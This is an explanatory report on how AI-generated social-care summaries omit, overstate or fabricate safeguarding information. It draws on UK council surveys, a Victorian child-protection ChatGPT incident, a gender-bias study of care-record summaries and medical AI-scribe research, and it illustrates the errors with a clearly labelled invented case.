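# Omission and overstatement in AI-generated social-care summaries, and their effect on human reviewers

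## What AI case summaries are and who reads them

An AI case summary is text that a language model produces from the records of a social-care case, for use in that case. It may be a draft note of a visit, an assessment of someone's needs, or a chronology (a dated list of the main events in a person's life). Social workers in the United Kingdom have long complained that paperwork takes up most of their week, and councils have bought or built AI summary tools mainly to reduce it. In *Transcribing trust* (2025), Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, wrote that these tools took off in the public sector in 2025. Parker listed a government-built tool called Minute and a commercial one, Magic Notes, among those in use.

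The source record is the material the model works from, which may be a recording, a transcript, a worker's notes or a whole case file. The term "summary" covers two rather different products, distinguished mostly by their source record.

### The summary of one conversation

An AI transcription tool records a conversation, turns the speech into text, and uses a language model to summarise it. According to Iriss, a Scottish organisation that supports social services, one such tool, Magic Notes, produces notes and assessments in custom formats, with action points, which the worker can copy into any case management system (the database that holds the official file). *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking*, a peer-reviewed article on carers' attitudes in England, describes tools that summarise assessment meetings into standardised templates. The model sorts the conversation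 under headings the council wrote in advance, so a remark that fits none of them has no obvious place in the summary.

In CELCIS's February 2026 webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Stephen Morgan, chief social work officer of Dumfries and Galloway Council, described how his council uses such a tool. A worker records a meeting, in person or online, and the tool transcribes it and drafts a note. The worker must edit every note and take ownership of it before copying it into the council's system, and first-line managers add a further quality check. The council uses the tool for supervision sessions and chats with a child about school, but also for initial referral discussions and child planning meetings, where the wording matters much more.

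Morgan called the tool a Dictaphone with a typist built in, and said that the council does not ask it to analyse anything. That is a fair description of the transcript but fits the summary less well, because a typist types every word, while reducing an hour of speech to a page means leaving most of the words out.

Not everyone follows the full routine. For its report *Scribe and Prejudice*, the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed social workers and managers across 17 authorities in England and Scotland. According to a summary of the report by CASCAIDr (2026), a legal-advice organisation for social care, some workers let the tool record and summarise the meeting, some recorded it but wrote the report themselves, and others recorded nothing and dictated or typed their notes into the tool afterwards. In the last case, the source record is the worker's recollection, so anyone checking the summary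 later can compare it with those notes but not with what the family said.

Developers design the tools so that a worker must approve the text before anything proceeds. How the text gets from the tool into other systems also varies. *Making Visible, Making Invisible* reports a two-week South Korean trial in which four social workers in older-adult care re-entered the output into their existing systems and corrected errors as they did so. A worker who pastes in a finished note can do so without rereading it.

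### The summary of a long case file

A child's file may hold years of visit notes, school reports, police notifications and emails. CYP Now's *Councils use artificial intelligence to improve children's services efficiency* describes notes, forms, assessments and uploaded images stored in different formats within one system, so that finding a fact means searching several places. Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), a report for the Department for Education, gives the fullest account of what AI might do about this. Guidance asks social workers for short, analytical notes, but they tend to write long, descriptive ones in which important information is hard to find.

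North Yorkshire's answer was an application it calls cognitive search. The software first reads and indexes every item in the system. A social worker then types a question in ordinary language, for instance about a child's safety plan, and gets back a summary drawn from case notes, reports and other documents. Research in Practice also describes tools that generate a case summary from the whole record and output it into a form, report or plan. Chronologies are another use: the 16 Scottish justice social workers who tried ChatGPT on fictional cases for Iriss particularly valued its ability to produce them. (Iriss warns that using an open tool like ChatGPT on a real case would breach data protection law.)

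The system indexes the case file, a worker asks a question, and the system retrieves relevant passages and summarises them for the worker to read. The summary cannot include passages that the search misses, so its content depends heavily on how the question is worded. There may also be no sign-off, and a worker can read the answer and act on it without any of it being recorded in the file.

Research in Practice's evidence came from a desk review, 18 interviews, two focus groups and several wider discussions, with most of the engagement taking place between July and November 2024. No children or families took part. The evidence covers the types of tool well but includes little on their accuracy. England's first national guidance on AI in social care, published in November 2026, has since listed both summarising case notes and searching complex case histories among its uses, according to News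 Anyway's *Government publishes first AI guidance for children's and adult social care* (2026).

### How many councils use them

The best figures cover children's services in England. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, ran an online survey with the Department for Education from 13 November to 14 December 2025, and 110 of 151 authorities (73%) responded. In the results, published as *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026), 79% of responding authorities said they used AI in children's services. Only 4% had an AI strategy specific to those services, while 38% had one for the whole authority, 46% were still developing one and 7% had none. Usage guidance for staff was more common, reported by 74%.

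The 79% figure covers AI used for "any work, tasks or processes", so it would include a council whose staff only draft letters with it. Among the authorities using AI, 95% used Microsoft Copilot, a general assistant that comes with standard office software and that staff may be using informally. The 53% that had Magic Notes is a more informative figure, because a council has to buy that tool separately. This works out to roughly 42% of all responding authorities (53% of 79%). The share using AI for some kind of summarising is probably at least that high, since Copilot can summarise too.

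The inspectorate Ofsted had given a "requires improvement" rating to 32% of the councils that did not respond to the survey, compared with 15% of those that did. The survey therefore underrepresents councils with weaker services, though it is unclear whether those councils use AI more or less than the rest.

There is less data on adult care. County Councils Network's *County Spotlight shines a light on how councils are embracing technology* reports that, of the county and unitary councils that had rolled out AI, 70% used it in adult social care and 54% in children's services. An earlier survey, the Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025), gives figures of 44% for adult social care and 31% for children's services among councils using or exploring AI. Only a third of councils replied, and the Local Government Association warns against treating them as representative. Both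 surveys put adult care ahead of children's services, but they support little more than that. The government acknowledged in its call for evidence, *AI and other digital technology in children's social care*, that it had limited information on how practitioners were using the technology.

The number of councils that have a tool is also a poor guide to how many workers use it. Dumfries and Galloway trained 1,100 staff on Magic Notes but did not require them to use it, and had about 300 regular users by February 2026.

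### Safeguarding concerns and decision thresholds

A safeguarding concern is information suggesting that a child or an adult at risk may be suffering, or may later suffer, abuse or neglect. It is weaker than a finding, so a bruise with an odd explanation is a safeguarding concern even if it later turns out the child fell off a bicycle.

How a council responds to a concern depends on decision thresholds, the levels of need, suspicion or proof at which someone may or must act. In England, the Children Act 1989 requires a council to make enquiries when it has reasonable cause to suspect that a child in its area is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. The threshold for a full care order is higher. A court can make one only if it finds, beyond mere suspicion, that the child is suffering or likely to suffer such harm, and that the cause is the care the child receives or the child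 being beyond parental control. For adults, the Care Act 2014 requires enquiries when a council has reasonable cause to suspect that someone with care needs is experiencing or at risk of abuse or neglect, and cannot protect themselves because of those needs.

"Reasonable cause to suspect" is a low threshold that one or two facts can meet, so a summary that omits those facts can keep a case below it. One risk that CASCAIDr draws from the Ada Lovelace report is that the wording of AI-created records can also affect thresholds and court decisions.

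### Who reads the summary, and when

Anyone who relies on a summary or approves it is, for present purposes, a reviewer. A conversation with a family in England might pass through these hands:

| Reviewer | When the summary arrives | Present at the conversation? | What the reviewer has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioner | The same day, or soon after | Yes | Whether the draft is right, and what to do next |
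| First-line manager | Around the time it enters the file | Usually not | Whether to accept the record, and whether to start enquiries |
| Chair of a child protection conference | Weeks later, often inside a longer report | No | With other agencies, whether the child needs a protection plan |
| Next worker | On taking over the case, perhaps years later | No | Whom to see first and what to ask |
| Court | If the council brings proceedings | No | Whether the evidence justifies an order |

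The third column matters most. The practitioner can compare the draft with what they remember of the meeting, such as the mother's tone or a question nobody answered. Readers in the rows below have only the text. They can check whether it is sensible and consistent, but they cannot tell that something is missing unless they open the source record, assuming the council kept it and they have time.

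Morgan wants managers to check that records are individual to the child and do not look machine-made. A manager can judge both by reading the record alone, so a warm, specific, well-written note would pass this check even if it left out the one worrying thing a child said.

A file summary is harder to check, because the worker reading it usually witnessed few of the events it describes. A worker who asks for a summary of six years of notes may have been present for only the last four months. The professional signature that councils rely on provides much less assurance when the events happened under three previous workers than when the signatory was in the room.

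Families also witness the events being recorded, but they rarely see the text while it could still make a difference. In the Local Government Association's survey, 5% of authorities had technology that let parents or carers view a child's records, and 4% had it for children and young people. Morgan spoke of adults coming back to ask for their files, long after the decisions were made. Courts may read the records too. In the same webinar, the Ada Lovelace researcher Oliver Bruff raised the open question of how much weight a court should put on a record containing AI-generated errors, compared with one that a person wrote.

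### An invented case, and three kinds of error

The following file is invented. Ellie is six, and her file contains these facts among many routine entries:

- (a) In month 4 her school noted a bruise and two conflicting explanations for it.
- (b) Her mother had treatment for depression five years ago and recovered.
- (c) Police once attended an argument at the home and found no offence.
- (d) Her school attendance is good.
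- (e) The home was tidy at three visits.
- (f) In month 11 a worker saw Ellie fall silent when her stepfather came in.

None of this establishes that anyone has hurt Ellie. Facts (a) and (f) are seven months apart and came from different people, and together they give a careful reader a reason to ask more questions. Now suppose that a tool condenses the file to this:

> Ellie attends school regularly and lives in a tidy home. Her mother suffers from depression. There is a history of domestic abuse in the household. Ellie says that her mother is often in bed when she gets home.

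An omission is information relevant to a decision that is in the source record but missing from the summary, such as a bruise or a person's silence.

An overstatement makes a risk more certain, serious, recent or frequent than the source record supports. "Suffers from depression" presents an illness from five years ago as current. "A history of domestic abuse" presents one argument, in which police found no offence, as a pattern of harm. An omission can cause an overstatement, as in the depression example, which leaves out the date and the recovery.

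A fabrication, which AI researchers usually call a hallucination, is a statement with no basis in the source record. Ellie's remark about her mother is a fabrication because nothing in the file resembles it. A fabrication that invents a risk is the extreme case of overstatement. The domestic-abuse sentence is a less extreme overstatement because it is loosely based on a real police visit.

These errors do not cancel out. A manager who reads the four sentences might be about as worried as the full file warrants, but still send someone to ask about the mother's health when the open questions concern a bruise and a stepfather. The worker from month 11 would probably notice that the summary left out the silence, but a conference chair who never met the family would have no reason to.

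Every summary has to leave something out, so what counts as an omission depends on the decision being made. Suppose a different summary kept the bruise but dropped the good attendance and the tidy home. A manager deciding whether to start enquiries would still see the most important fact, but a court weighing the whole of Ellie's care would be missing evidence in the family's favour.

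## Errors found so far in social-care records

Social workers have described errors in real records similar to those in Ellie's invented file, and a privacy regulator has found one in a report submitted to a court. The published evidence is still limited, and most of it comes from one set of interviews about AI transcription tools, one Australian investigation and one experiment on English care records.

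### Errors that social workers caught

The interviews come from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, published in February 2026. According to CASCAIDr, the institute carried out 39 interviews between spring and autumn 2025. Oliver Bruff told the CELCIS webinar that most were with social workers who had used the tools, and the rest were with senior managers who buy or evaluate them and experts from industry and universities. So fewer than 39 people were describing their own casework.

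In the most alarming example, a social worker told the researchers that the tool's record of a conversation described someone as having symptoms of suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's own life), when nobody had discussed anything of the sort. The worker noticed the fabrication while checking the draft and removed it before the record went onto the council's system.

CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from a Christian charity, presents Bruff's example as one of several erroneous warnings in official records. Bruff described a single instance, and it never entered the official record. If the worker had missed it, anyone reading the file later would have had no way to tell it from a real disclosure.

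Another example is closer to an omission. A child was distressed by their parents' intense arguments at home. The worker wanted the document to cover this, but it contained remarks about the weather or someone's pets. Bruff spoke of irrelevant information "getting in the way", so it is unclear whether the arguments were missing or just hard to find among the other details.

He also did not say which step of the process went wrong, which affects how easily anyone could find the error afterwards. If the speech recognition misheard the child, the transcript is wrong too, and comparing the summary with it would not reveal the error. If the language model picked the wrong details from an accurate transcript, someone can still read the child's words in the transcript.

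Interviewees also reported misspelt names and the names of the wrong people. A misspelling is usually harmless, but a wrong name can be serious in a household with two children or two adult men, because the record may attribute a bruise or shouting to the wrong person. Some complaints were about tone. One social worker called the way her tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

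Even the interviewees who were keenest on the tools reported errors, so a dislike of technology is unlikely to explain the reports. The interviews show that errors occur but not how often, because interviewees recalled the errors that stuck in their minds and nobody counted the notes that were fine. Interviewees also could not report errors they never saw. None said that errors remained in their own records, but some were worried about errors they saw in their colleagues' work. The interviewees may have been unusually careful, or they may have missed errors in their own records.

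Councils could supply the missing figures from their own trials. Bruff said a few had done thorough evaluations, some of them involving people with experience of care, but most concentrated on the time saved and did not look at the quality of the records. Councils often buy these tools because they are short of staff, so they need to show that the tools save time. According to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*, the institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch".

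Suppliers and councils both told the institute that social workers check the drafts for accuracy. Bruff said the principle of a "human in the loop" was ubiquitous in the institute's interviews with industry. Social workers accept that responsibility, but they differ significantly in how reliable they think the tools are and in what they think the check involves, according to a passage of the report that appears in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*.

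The reviewer caught the error in the suicidal-ideation example, but the conditions were close to ideal. The reviewer had taken part in the conversation, and the error was a dramatic claim that anyone present would have remembered if it had been made. In the Victorian case, neither the report's author nor a manager stopped it.

### A risk listed as a family strength

Around September 2023, a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT while drafting a report for the Children's Court. That December, the worker's employer, the Department of Families, Fairness and Housing, notified the state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC). OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) describes the incident.

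The case concerned a young child whose parents faced charges relating to sexual offences, though not against the child. Within days of learning this, child protection staff judged the child to be at unacceptable risk and applied to the court, which made interim orders removing the child from the parents' care. The worker's report came later, while the department was seeking a longer-term order. This type of report covers the risks to the child and the family's strengths and protective factors, and the court uses it to decide whether the child needs protection and what order to make.

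One part of the report recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. A later part listed the same doll among the family's strengths, as evidence that the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys" and were supporting the child's development.

Nobody can reconstruct exactly how this happened, because ChatGPT keeps conversation history in the user's own account and the department's logs recorded only that staff had visited the site. The worker, who later resigned, admitted using ChatGPT to save time and turn dot points into full paragraphs, but denied entering personal information. OVIC did not accept the denial, because the passages that looked machine-made were full of people's names, and it seemed unlikely that someone trying to save time would have removed every name and then put them all back. Colleagues also said the worker had typed in clients' names when demonstrating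 the tool to them.

According to OVIC, the worker gave ChatGPT facts from the case, and the model, which predicts likely wording, failed to take account of their context. This is plausible because a child's toys are a mild sign of good care in most homes, and a reader would expect to find them in a passage on family strengths. OVIC thought the analysis so inappropriate that no human practitioner could reasonably have produced it.

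The error does not fit neatly into the categories of omission, overstatement and fabrication. The doll was real, and the report described elsewhere what the father had done, but the strengths passage omitted that fact, which was the only reason the doll was relevant to the case. The passage therefore presented evidence of risk as reassuring, the reverse of an overstatement. Someone who turned straight to the family's strengths would have had no reason to look for the contradiction, though a close reader of the whole report could have spotted it.

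Other wording also made the case seem less serious. The department told OVIC that the passage described violent and deviant sexual behaviour as "alleged misconduct" and credited the adults with caring and supportive parenting. Elsewhere the report played down the possible long-term effects on the child. It also contained American spellings and some sentences that made no sense.

The worker claimed to check and edit what ChatGPT produced. The team manager then reviewed the report and signed it off, and it went to the court. About a week later, on the day of a further hearing, one of the department's lawyers read the report, was troubled by its strange language and weak risk assessment, and raised concerns that ChatGPT had been used. The department arranged with the court to withdraw the report, submitted a replacement and told the people affected.

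OVIC concluded that the report had played down the risk and could have affected decisions about the child's care, but that it did not change the department's or the court's decisions. It probably helped that the court had already removed the child under interim orders and that the lawyer found the problem fairly quickly. A similar report might have done more damage if the child had still been at home.

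OVIC found serious breaches of two privacy principles, one on the accuracy of personal information and one on its security. At the time of the incident, the department had general policies on technology and privacy but no rules on generative AI, no training on it for ordinary staff and no technical barrier to using it. The department issued its first guidance on these tools afterwards, on 25 October 2023. OVIC thought the guidance was broadly sound but considered the risks in child protection too great for guidance alone to manage.

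OVIC therefore issued a compliance notice requiring six actions. The department had to tell child protection staff not to use web-based generative AI text tools for their work, block 15 named tools, scan regularly for similar ones, and prevent staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot. It also had to notify OVIC once these measures were in place and report on how well they worked. The blocks were to last until 5 November 2026, although the department could ask for changes if it had very strong evidence of better controls. In England, by contrast, nearly all the authorities using AI in children's services reported using Copilot in the Local Government Association's survey.

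The department accepted that it had breached both principles but called the case an isolated incident. It also argued that the investigation had not found that any staff had used generative AI to produce content for sensitive work. OVIC replied that it had found, on the balance of probabilities, that staff had done so. OVIC still cites the case in *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026), its guidance for other public bodies.

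The worker drafted this report with ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, rather than a dedicated summary tool. ChatGPT had no recording of a conversation and no council template to work from, and the department had no copy of what the worker typed. The case therefore can't be used to estimate how often a product like Magic Notes would make such an error, but it shows that a false reassurance in fluent prose can get past an author and a manager and reach a court. The department acknowledged that poorly checked output from "secure and sanctioned" tools, including its own version of Copilot, also posed a significant risk to the accuracy of its information.

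### The same needs under a different gender

In both cases someone eventually noticed that the text was wrong. An omission that nobody notices is much harder to study, because a researcher needs something to compare the summary with. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) compared each summary with a second one, generated from the same record with only the person's gender changed.

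The idea behind this is counterfactual fairness. A system is fair to a person if changing only that person's gender (or race, or another protected characteristic) would not change how likely the system is to produce any given output. The definition suits systems that produce a single number, such as an insurance premium. Two summaries can differ in far more ways than two numbers, so Rickman compared their emotional tone, the topics they covered and how often they used individual words.

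The records came from a London council, dated from 2010 to 2020, and covered 3,046 older people receiving care. Rickman used the "pen portraits" in which social workers had described each person's needs, 2,030 of which were at least 200 words long. He then removed duplicates, texts of more than 500 words (too long for his equipment), texts that mentioned domestic violence, and texts that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy.

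Llama 3, a language model from Meta, corrected the spelling and punctuation in each remaining text and then produced a version with the gender swapped. For example, "Mrs Smith is an 87 year old, white British woman" became "Mr Smith is an 87 year old, white British man". Software checked that both versions had the same number of sentences and the same number of words in each sentence, ignoring words such as "man" and "woman". Rickman discarded any pair that failed, which left 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men.

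Four models then summarised each version of every record six times, with a different length limit each time, producing 29,616 summaries (617 records × 2 genders × 4 models × 6 lengths). Meta's BART and Google's T5, both from 2019, served as benchmarks. The other two models were Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference in topics or individual words, and none in tone when Rickman compared its summaries of men and women directly. Gemma showed the most. Its summaries of men contained more about physical and mental health, and described disability more directly:

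| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The gap is about 5% for physical health terms and about 8% for mental health terms. Each column covers 3,702 summaries, so the men's summaries contained roughly one extra physical health term for every five or six summaries. Some individual words are rarer but have proportionally much larger gaps. For example, "complex" appeared 4.5 times per 100 summaries of men and 2.8 times per 100 summaries of women.

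The last row of the table reflects a difference in how Gemma opened its summaries. It often began a woman's summary with a sentence about the document, such as "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", whereas a man's summary simply described the man. When the length limit is tight, a sentence about the document uses up space without telling the reader anything.

The measures of tone are less useful. Gemma's summaries of women scored as more positive than those of men on both of the tools that Rickman used to rate tone, but only slightly, by 0.007 and 0.042 on scales from 0 to 1. The two tools also barely agreed with each other about which summaries were positive. The word counts and the pairs of summaries are easier to interpret. These pairs are from Gemma:

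| From the record as a man's | From the same record as a woman's |
|---|---|
| In hospital after a fall, with delirium, a chest infection and Covid 19 | In hospital after a fall, with "subsequent health complications" |
| Referred for reassessment after a serious fall and a broken bone in the neck | "current situation and her healthcare needs" |
| "unable to access the community" | Despite mobility and memory problems, "able to manage her daily activities" |
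| Complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility | "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care" |

In the first two pairs, the woman's version omits the diagnoses or the injury, which a care manager would want to know about when deciding how soon to visit. The other two pairs are harder to judge because both summaries may be accurate. A person can be unable to go out alone and still manage at home. The summaries describe different aspects of the same person's situation, so a reviewer who checked the woman's version for false statements might well find none.

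In two pairs of summaries from the older models, BART and T5, the woman comes across as more difficult than the man, rather than as having fewer needs. BART gave the same information about a man and a woman who said they needed no support, but added that the woman "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs". T5 described a man as reluctant to accept cream for a rash, and a woman as someone who "occasionally refuses care" and was "verbally and physically abusive". BART used the word "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men. The difference was not statistically significant, but Rickman pointed out that even one such sentence could affect how a care professional acts.

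Any one of these examples could be chance, because the models can produce a different summary each time they run, so the totals are more reliable than individual pairs. Rickman also repeated the test on around 400 synthetic case notes and found the same pattern, with clear differences in Gemma's summaries and none in Llama 3's.

Llama 3's clean result does not show that its summaries were complete. The test detects differences between the summaries of men and women, so a model that omitted a broken neck from both would pass. Rickman also mentions other research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content, so its result on care records may not apply to other material.

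All four models are now old. The two from 2024 had 7 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so they were small enough to run on an ordinary computer's graphics card. *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a later article, takes the contrast between Gemma and Llama 3 as a sign that the bias came from one model's training rather than being inherent in the technology. That seems right, but it also means a result for one model may not hold for another. Rickman tested nothing newer than the 2024 models, so a council cannot tell from the study whether the model behind its current tool behaves like Gemma or like Llama 3.

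In LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care*, a statement that accompanied the study, Rickman said he had found the problem in one model while "more are being deployed all the time", and called for rigorous testing of all of them. Rickman (2024) published the code and synthetic notes in *samrickman/evaluate-llm-gender-bias-ltc*, so anyone with access to care records can run the same test on a newer model.

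Some coverage went further than the evidence. Local Government Lawyer's *Large language models used by councils in England to support social workers* linked the finding to models in use at over half of English councils. That figure covers language models in general, and Rickman's paper does not identify any council that uses Gemma to summarise case notes.

### How often errors occur, and who is harmed

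None of this work provides an error rate for AI case summaries. The closest thing to a count of real cases comes from Victoria, where senior staff reviewed all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over 12 months, after the court report came to light. They found signs that someone had used ChatGPT in 100 cases, or about one in eight. This figure measures suspected use in a single team, where the worker's enthusiasm for ChatGPT was well known. The signs were mostly stylistic, and the reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a poor passage came from ChatGPT or from the weak practice they were also looking for.

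The reviewers judged that none of the other suspected uses could have affected a risk assessment as seriously as the court report, and OVIC agreed after looking at nine examples. One of the extracts OVIC published praised a parent's "unwavering dedication to the child's wellbeing".

Another extract described a filthy house at length, including a "musty odor" and mildew on the bathroom walls. If the worker's notes recorded only an untidy home, the extract overstated its condition. OVIC published no comparison with the notes, so nobody outside the department can tell whether it did.

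Rickman searched all the records and summaries for 54 medical terms to find out whether Gemma was leaving diagnoses out of women's summaries or inventing them in men's. He found 18 cases, about one for every 1,600 summaries, in which a summary contained a diagnosis that was absent from the record. Eleven were about women and seven about men. The low rate suggests that most of the gender differences came from omission. However, the search would have missed invented events, remarks and diagnoses not on the list, and Rickman did not count how many important facts the summaries left out overall.

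The Ada Lovelace interviews don't give the total number of records from which the reported errors came, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. A rate would be useful because even a rare error would appear in many files. CARE reports the institute's finding that 85 local authorities use AI transcription tools in social care.

There is even less evidence of harm. In the interviews, the worker removed the false suicidal ideation before anyone could act on it. In Victoria, the parents and the carer described feeling anxious and overwhelmed because they learned that their information had gone to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, not because of the errors in the report. Rickman argued that care managers might give women less help, or give it later, if summaries understated their needs. He thought it optimistic to expect an in-person visit to correct the impression entirely. But no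 care manager read the summaries as part of his study, so the effect on decisions remains a prediction. He also excluded domestic violence, so the study covers care needs much better than safeguarding concerns.

That no injury has been documented is only weak reassurance, because an error can appear in this kind of evidence only if someone notices it. In Victoria, odd language was part of what made the lawyer suspicious. A better-written report could have contained the same mistake about the doll and given the lawyer less reason to check it.

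## How a summary loses a safeguarding concern

An omission leaves no odd phrase to make a lawyer suspicious. A fact can be lost at any stage between the conversation and the finished page, and later stages cannot restore it unless someone goes back to an earlier record.

### What never reaches the transcript

Ellie's file contains the entry from month 11 because a worker saw her fall silent when her stepfather came in, and wrote it down. A transcript of an audio recording of the same visit would probably show Ellie talking about school, her stepfather saying hello, and then the adults talking, and it would not show her face even if it marked the pause.

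The British Association of Social Workers has warned that AI tools may ignore tone of voice and body language when they generate action points from a home visit, and it advises workers to keep taking their own notes (Stephenson and Samuel, *AI in social work*). Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist in California, told HealthDay (2026) that how manic patients speak is more important than what they say, and that his employer's note-taking software struggles to pick this up.

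One possible remedy is for the worker to describe aloud what they see, so that the tool records it. Katri Ylönen, a Finnish lecturer in social services whose argument appears in Verkkouutiset, doubts that this always works, because workers often make sense of what they saw only afterwards. It could also be unsafe, because a worker who remarked that Ellie had gone quiet would let her stepfather know that someone had noticed.

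A medical experiment gives some idea of how much an AI tool misses when it has only sound to work from. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, had ten pharmacists wear camera glasses while they acted out interviews about patients' medicines. A Google model then filled in 2,160 details from 100 recordings, once from the video and once from the sound alone. It left out 10 details with the video and 358 with only the sound. Without video, accuracy on the strength and form of a medicine, which is printed on the packet, fell from 97% to 28%, while accuracy on the reason for taking it, which people say aloud, stayed at 99%.

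The researchers had tuned their instructions for video, so better instructions might improve the audio result. Reading a label is also much easier than interpreting a child's silence, and the experiment gives no reason to think a camera would have caught Ellie's silence.

Spoken words can also go missing because speech recognition works better for some speakers than for others. In *Beyond human ears*, Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025) warn that the software behind AI transcription tools, which medical researchers call "AI scribes", transcribes Black patients less accurately than White patients. One of the studies they cite, *Decoding disparities*, tested speech recognition on conversations between patients and nurses during home visits. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* cites another study, by Koenecke and colleagues, in which error rates were twice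 as high for Black speakers. Both studies are American, so they are weak evidence of how accurately a British tool transcribes a Glaswegian grandmother or a father who learned English as an adult.

Lucas Seuren, who led a University of Edinburgh review of AI scribes, told Medical Economics (2026) that losing patients' stories could further disadvantage people already on the margins of health and social care.

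Children's speech is generally harder for these systems, which learn mostly from adults. A frightened six-year-old may mumble, stop halfway through a sentence or use a family word for a part of the body. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison of AI and human scribes across 710 emergency visits. The AI notes were about as good as the human ones for adults but worse for children. The comparison did not isolate the effect of children's speech, and the cause could equally be the number of people in the room.

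People often talk over each other during family visits. Menz and colleagues list overlapping dialogue and background noise among the conditions that could make their tool less accurate outside a quiet test, and Topaz and colleagues say current systems struggle to tell speakers apart. If a stepfather talks over a child, the software may lose the quieter voice. If it keeps the child's words but attributes them to her mother, the child's disclosure will appear in the record as an adult's remark.

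Some families speak through an interpreter, who may leave things out before their words reach the software. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports a simulation in which six of nine interpreter omissions carried through into one AI scribe's notes and seven into another's. Interpreter errors of all kinds were much more likely to reach the notes when they affected the patient's words (8 of 10 and 10 of 10) than the clinician's (3 of 10 and 2 of 10).

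### What the model leaves out

*For the record*, a review of voice tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, says that deciding what a summary can safely leave out takes judgement. It warns that AI notes can read fluently while missing something that would change a patient's treatment.

The size of a case file makes it harder to choose what to include in the summary. A model that can accept a thousand pages may not use every page equally well, and a fact in the middle can influence the output less than the same fact near the beginning or end. A council could test its own tool for this by placing one entry at different points in a test file and counting how often the summary includes it.

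The closest medical equivalent is software that summarises a patient's whole chart. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of written comments on such summaries from 10 physicians. Most were positive. When the physicians found inaccuracies, they reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information. They could report only the gaps they noticed, so the true number of omissions may be higher.

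A tool may also omit different facts each time it runs. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, researchers generated three notes for each of 14 cases. For some cases, the notes differed in length by nearly half, and the number and type of errors varied between notes of the same case. On average, 86.3% of errors were omissions. The model is now old, but a worker who generates only one summary still cannot know what a second would have included.

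A length limit forces the model to rank facts, and repetition is an obvious sign of importance. Ellie's file may mention her attendance every term and mentions the tidy home three times, but it mentions the bruise only once. A summary that reflects the overall balance of the file will therefore tend to keep the attendance and the tidy home over the bruise. Most readers of most documents want that balance, but in safeguarding a fact recorded only once may matter most.

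Raising the length limit may not help much if the model uses the extra words for the same themes. A manager also can't judge completeness by length. The emergency medicine review cites a study in which AI notes were shorter, and notes that this could reflect either efficiency or lost information.

Templates further limit what a summary includes. Suppose a council's form for older people has headings for washing, meals, medication and family support, and a woman mentions that her son now keeps her bank card. With no heading for money, the model may drop the remark or put it under family support, where it reads as help. A safeguarding heading would solve this only if the model classified the remark as a possible safeguarding concern. If the model wrote "nothing mentioned" under that heading, a reader might assume that someone had asked the woman about safeguarding.

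The instructions behind a template can make a large difference. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, nearly all of them mock GP appointments. In most experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the notes while the researchers varied its instructions, and doctors then checked the notes for errors. They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

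In one series of experiments, a model had to write notes in a fixed structure that would fit into patient-record systems. With the first version of the instructions, its 25 notes contained 61 major omissions. After the team added rules on style and headings, the same model made no major omissions under the final version, and minor omissions fell from 130 to 54. However, the team tested its revisions on the same consultations that had exposed the earlier errors, so those instructions might do less well on new ones.

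Summaries also become sources for other summaries. A visit note feeds an assessment, the assessment feeds a conference report, and the next worker may read only the report. If each step had an independent 90% chance of keeping a mention of a bruise, the chance of it remaining after three steps would be about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Later steps could be riskier than the first because the wording can soften. "A bruise with two conflicting explanations" may become "a bruise, which the family explained", and the next writer then has little reason to include it.

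Asgari and colleagues saw something similar when they added a step inside a single tool. To organise the details better, they had the model extract a list of facts from the transcript and then write the note from that list. Major omissions rose from 24 to 47 and minor ones from 114 to 188, compared with an experiment without this step. This is only one experiment with 25 notes, and it involves two steps within a few seconds rather than several documents over several years.

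### Why safeguarding concerns are especially exposed

Here is another invented summary of Ellie's file, exactly 40 words long:

> Ellie, aged six, attends school regularly, and workers found the home tidy on three visits. Her mother received treatment for depression five years ago and has since recovered. Police attended an argument at the home once and found no offence.

Every statement in this summary is true. It dates the depression, mentions the recovery and gives the outcome of the police visit, so it avoids the overstatements in the earlier version. But it leaves out the bruise (a) and the silence (f).

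A tool could produce this summary without making an obviously unreasonable choice. Six-year-olds often have bruises. The silence involved no injury or allegation, and the worker who recorded it may never have used the word "concern". A model that rated each entry separately could easily rank both below a police visit, and would miss that the two entries matter in combination.

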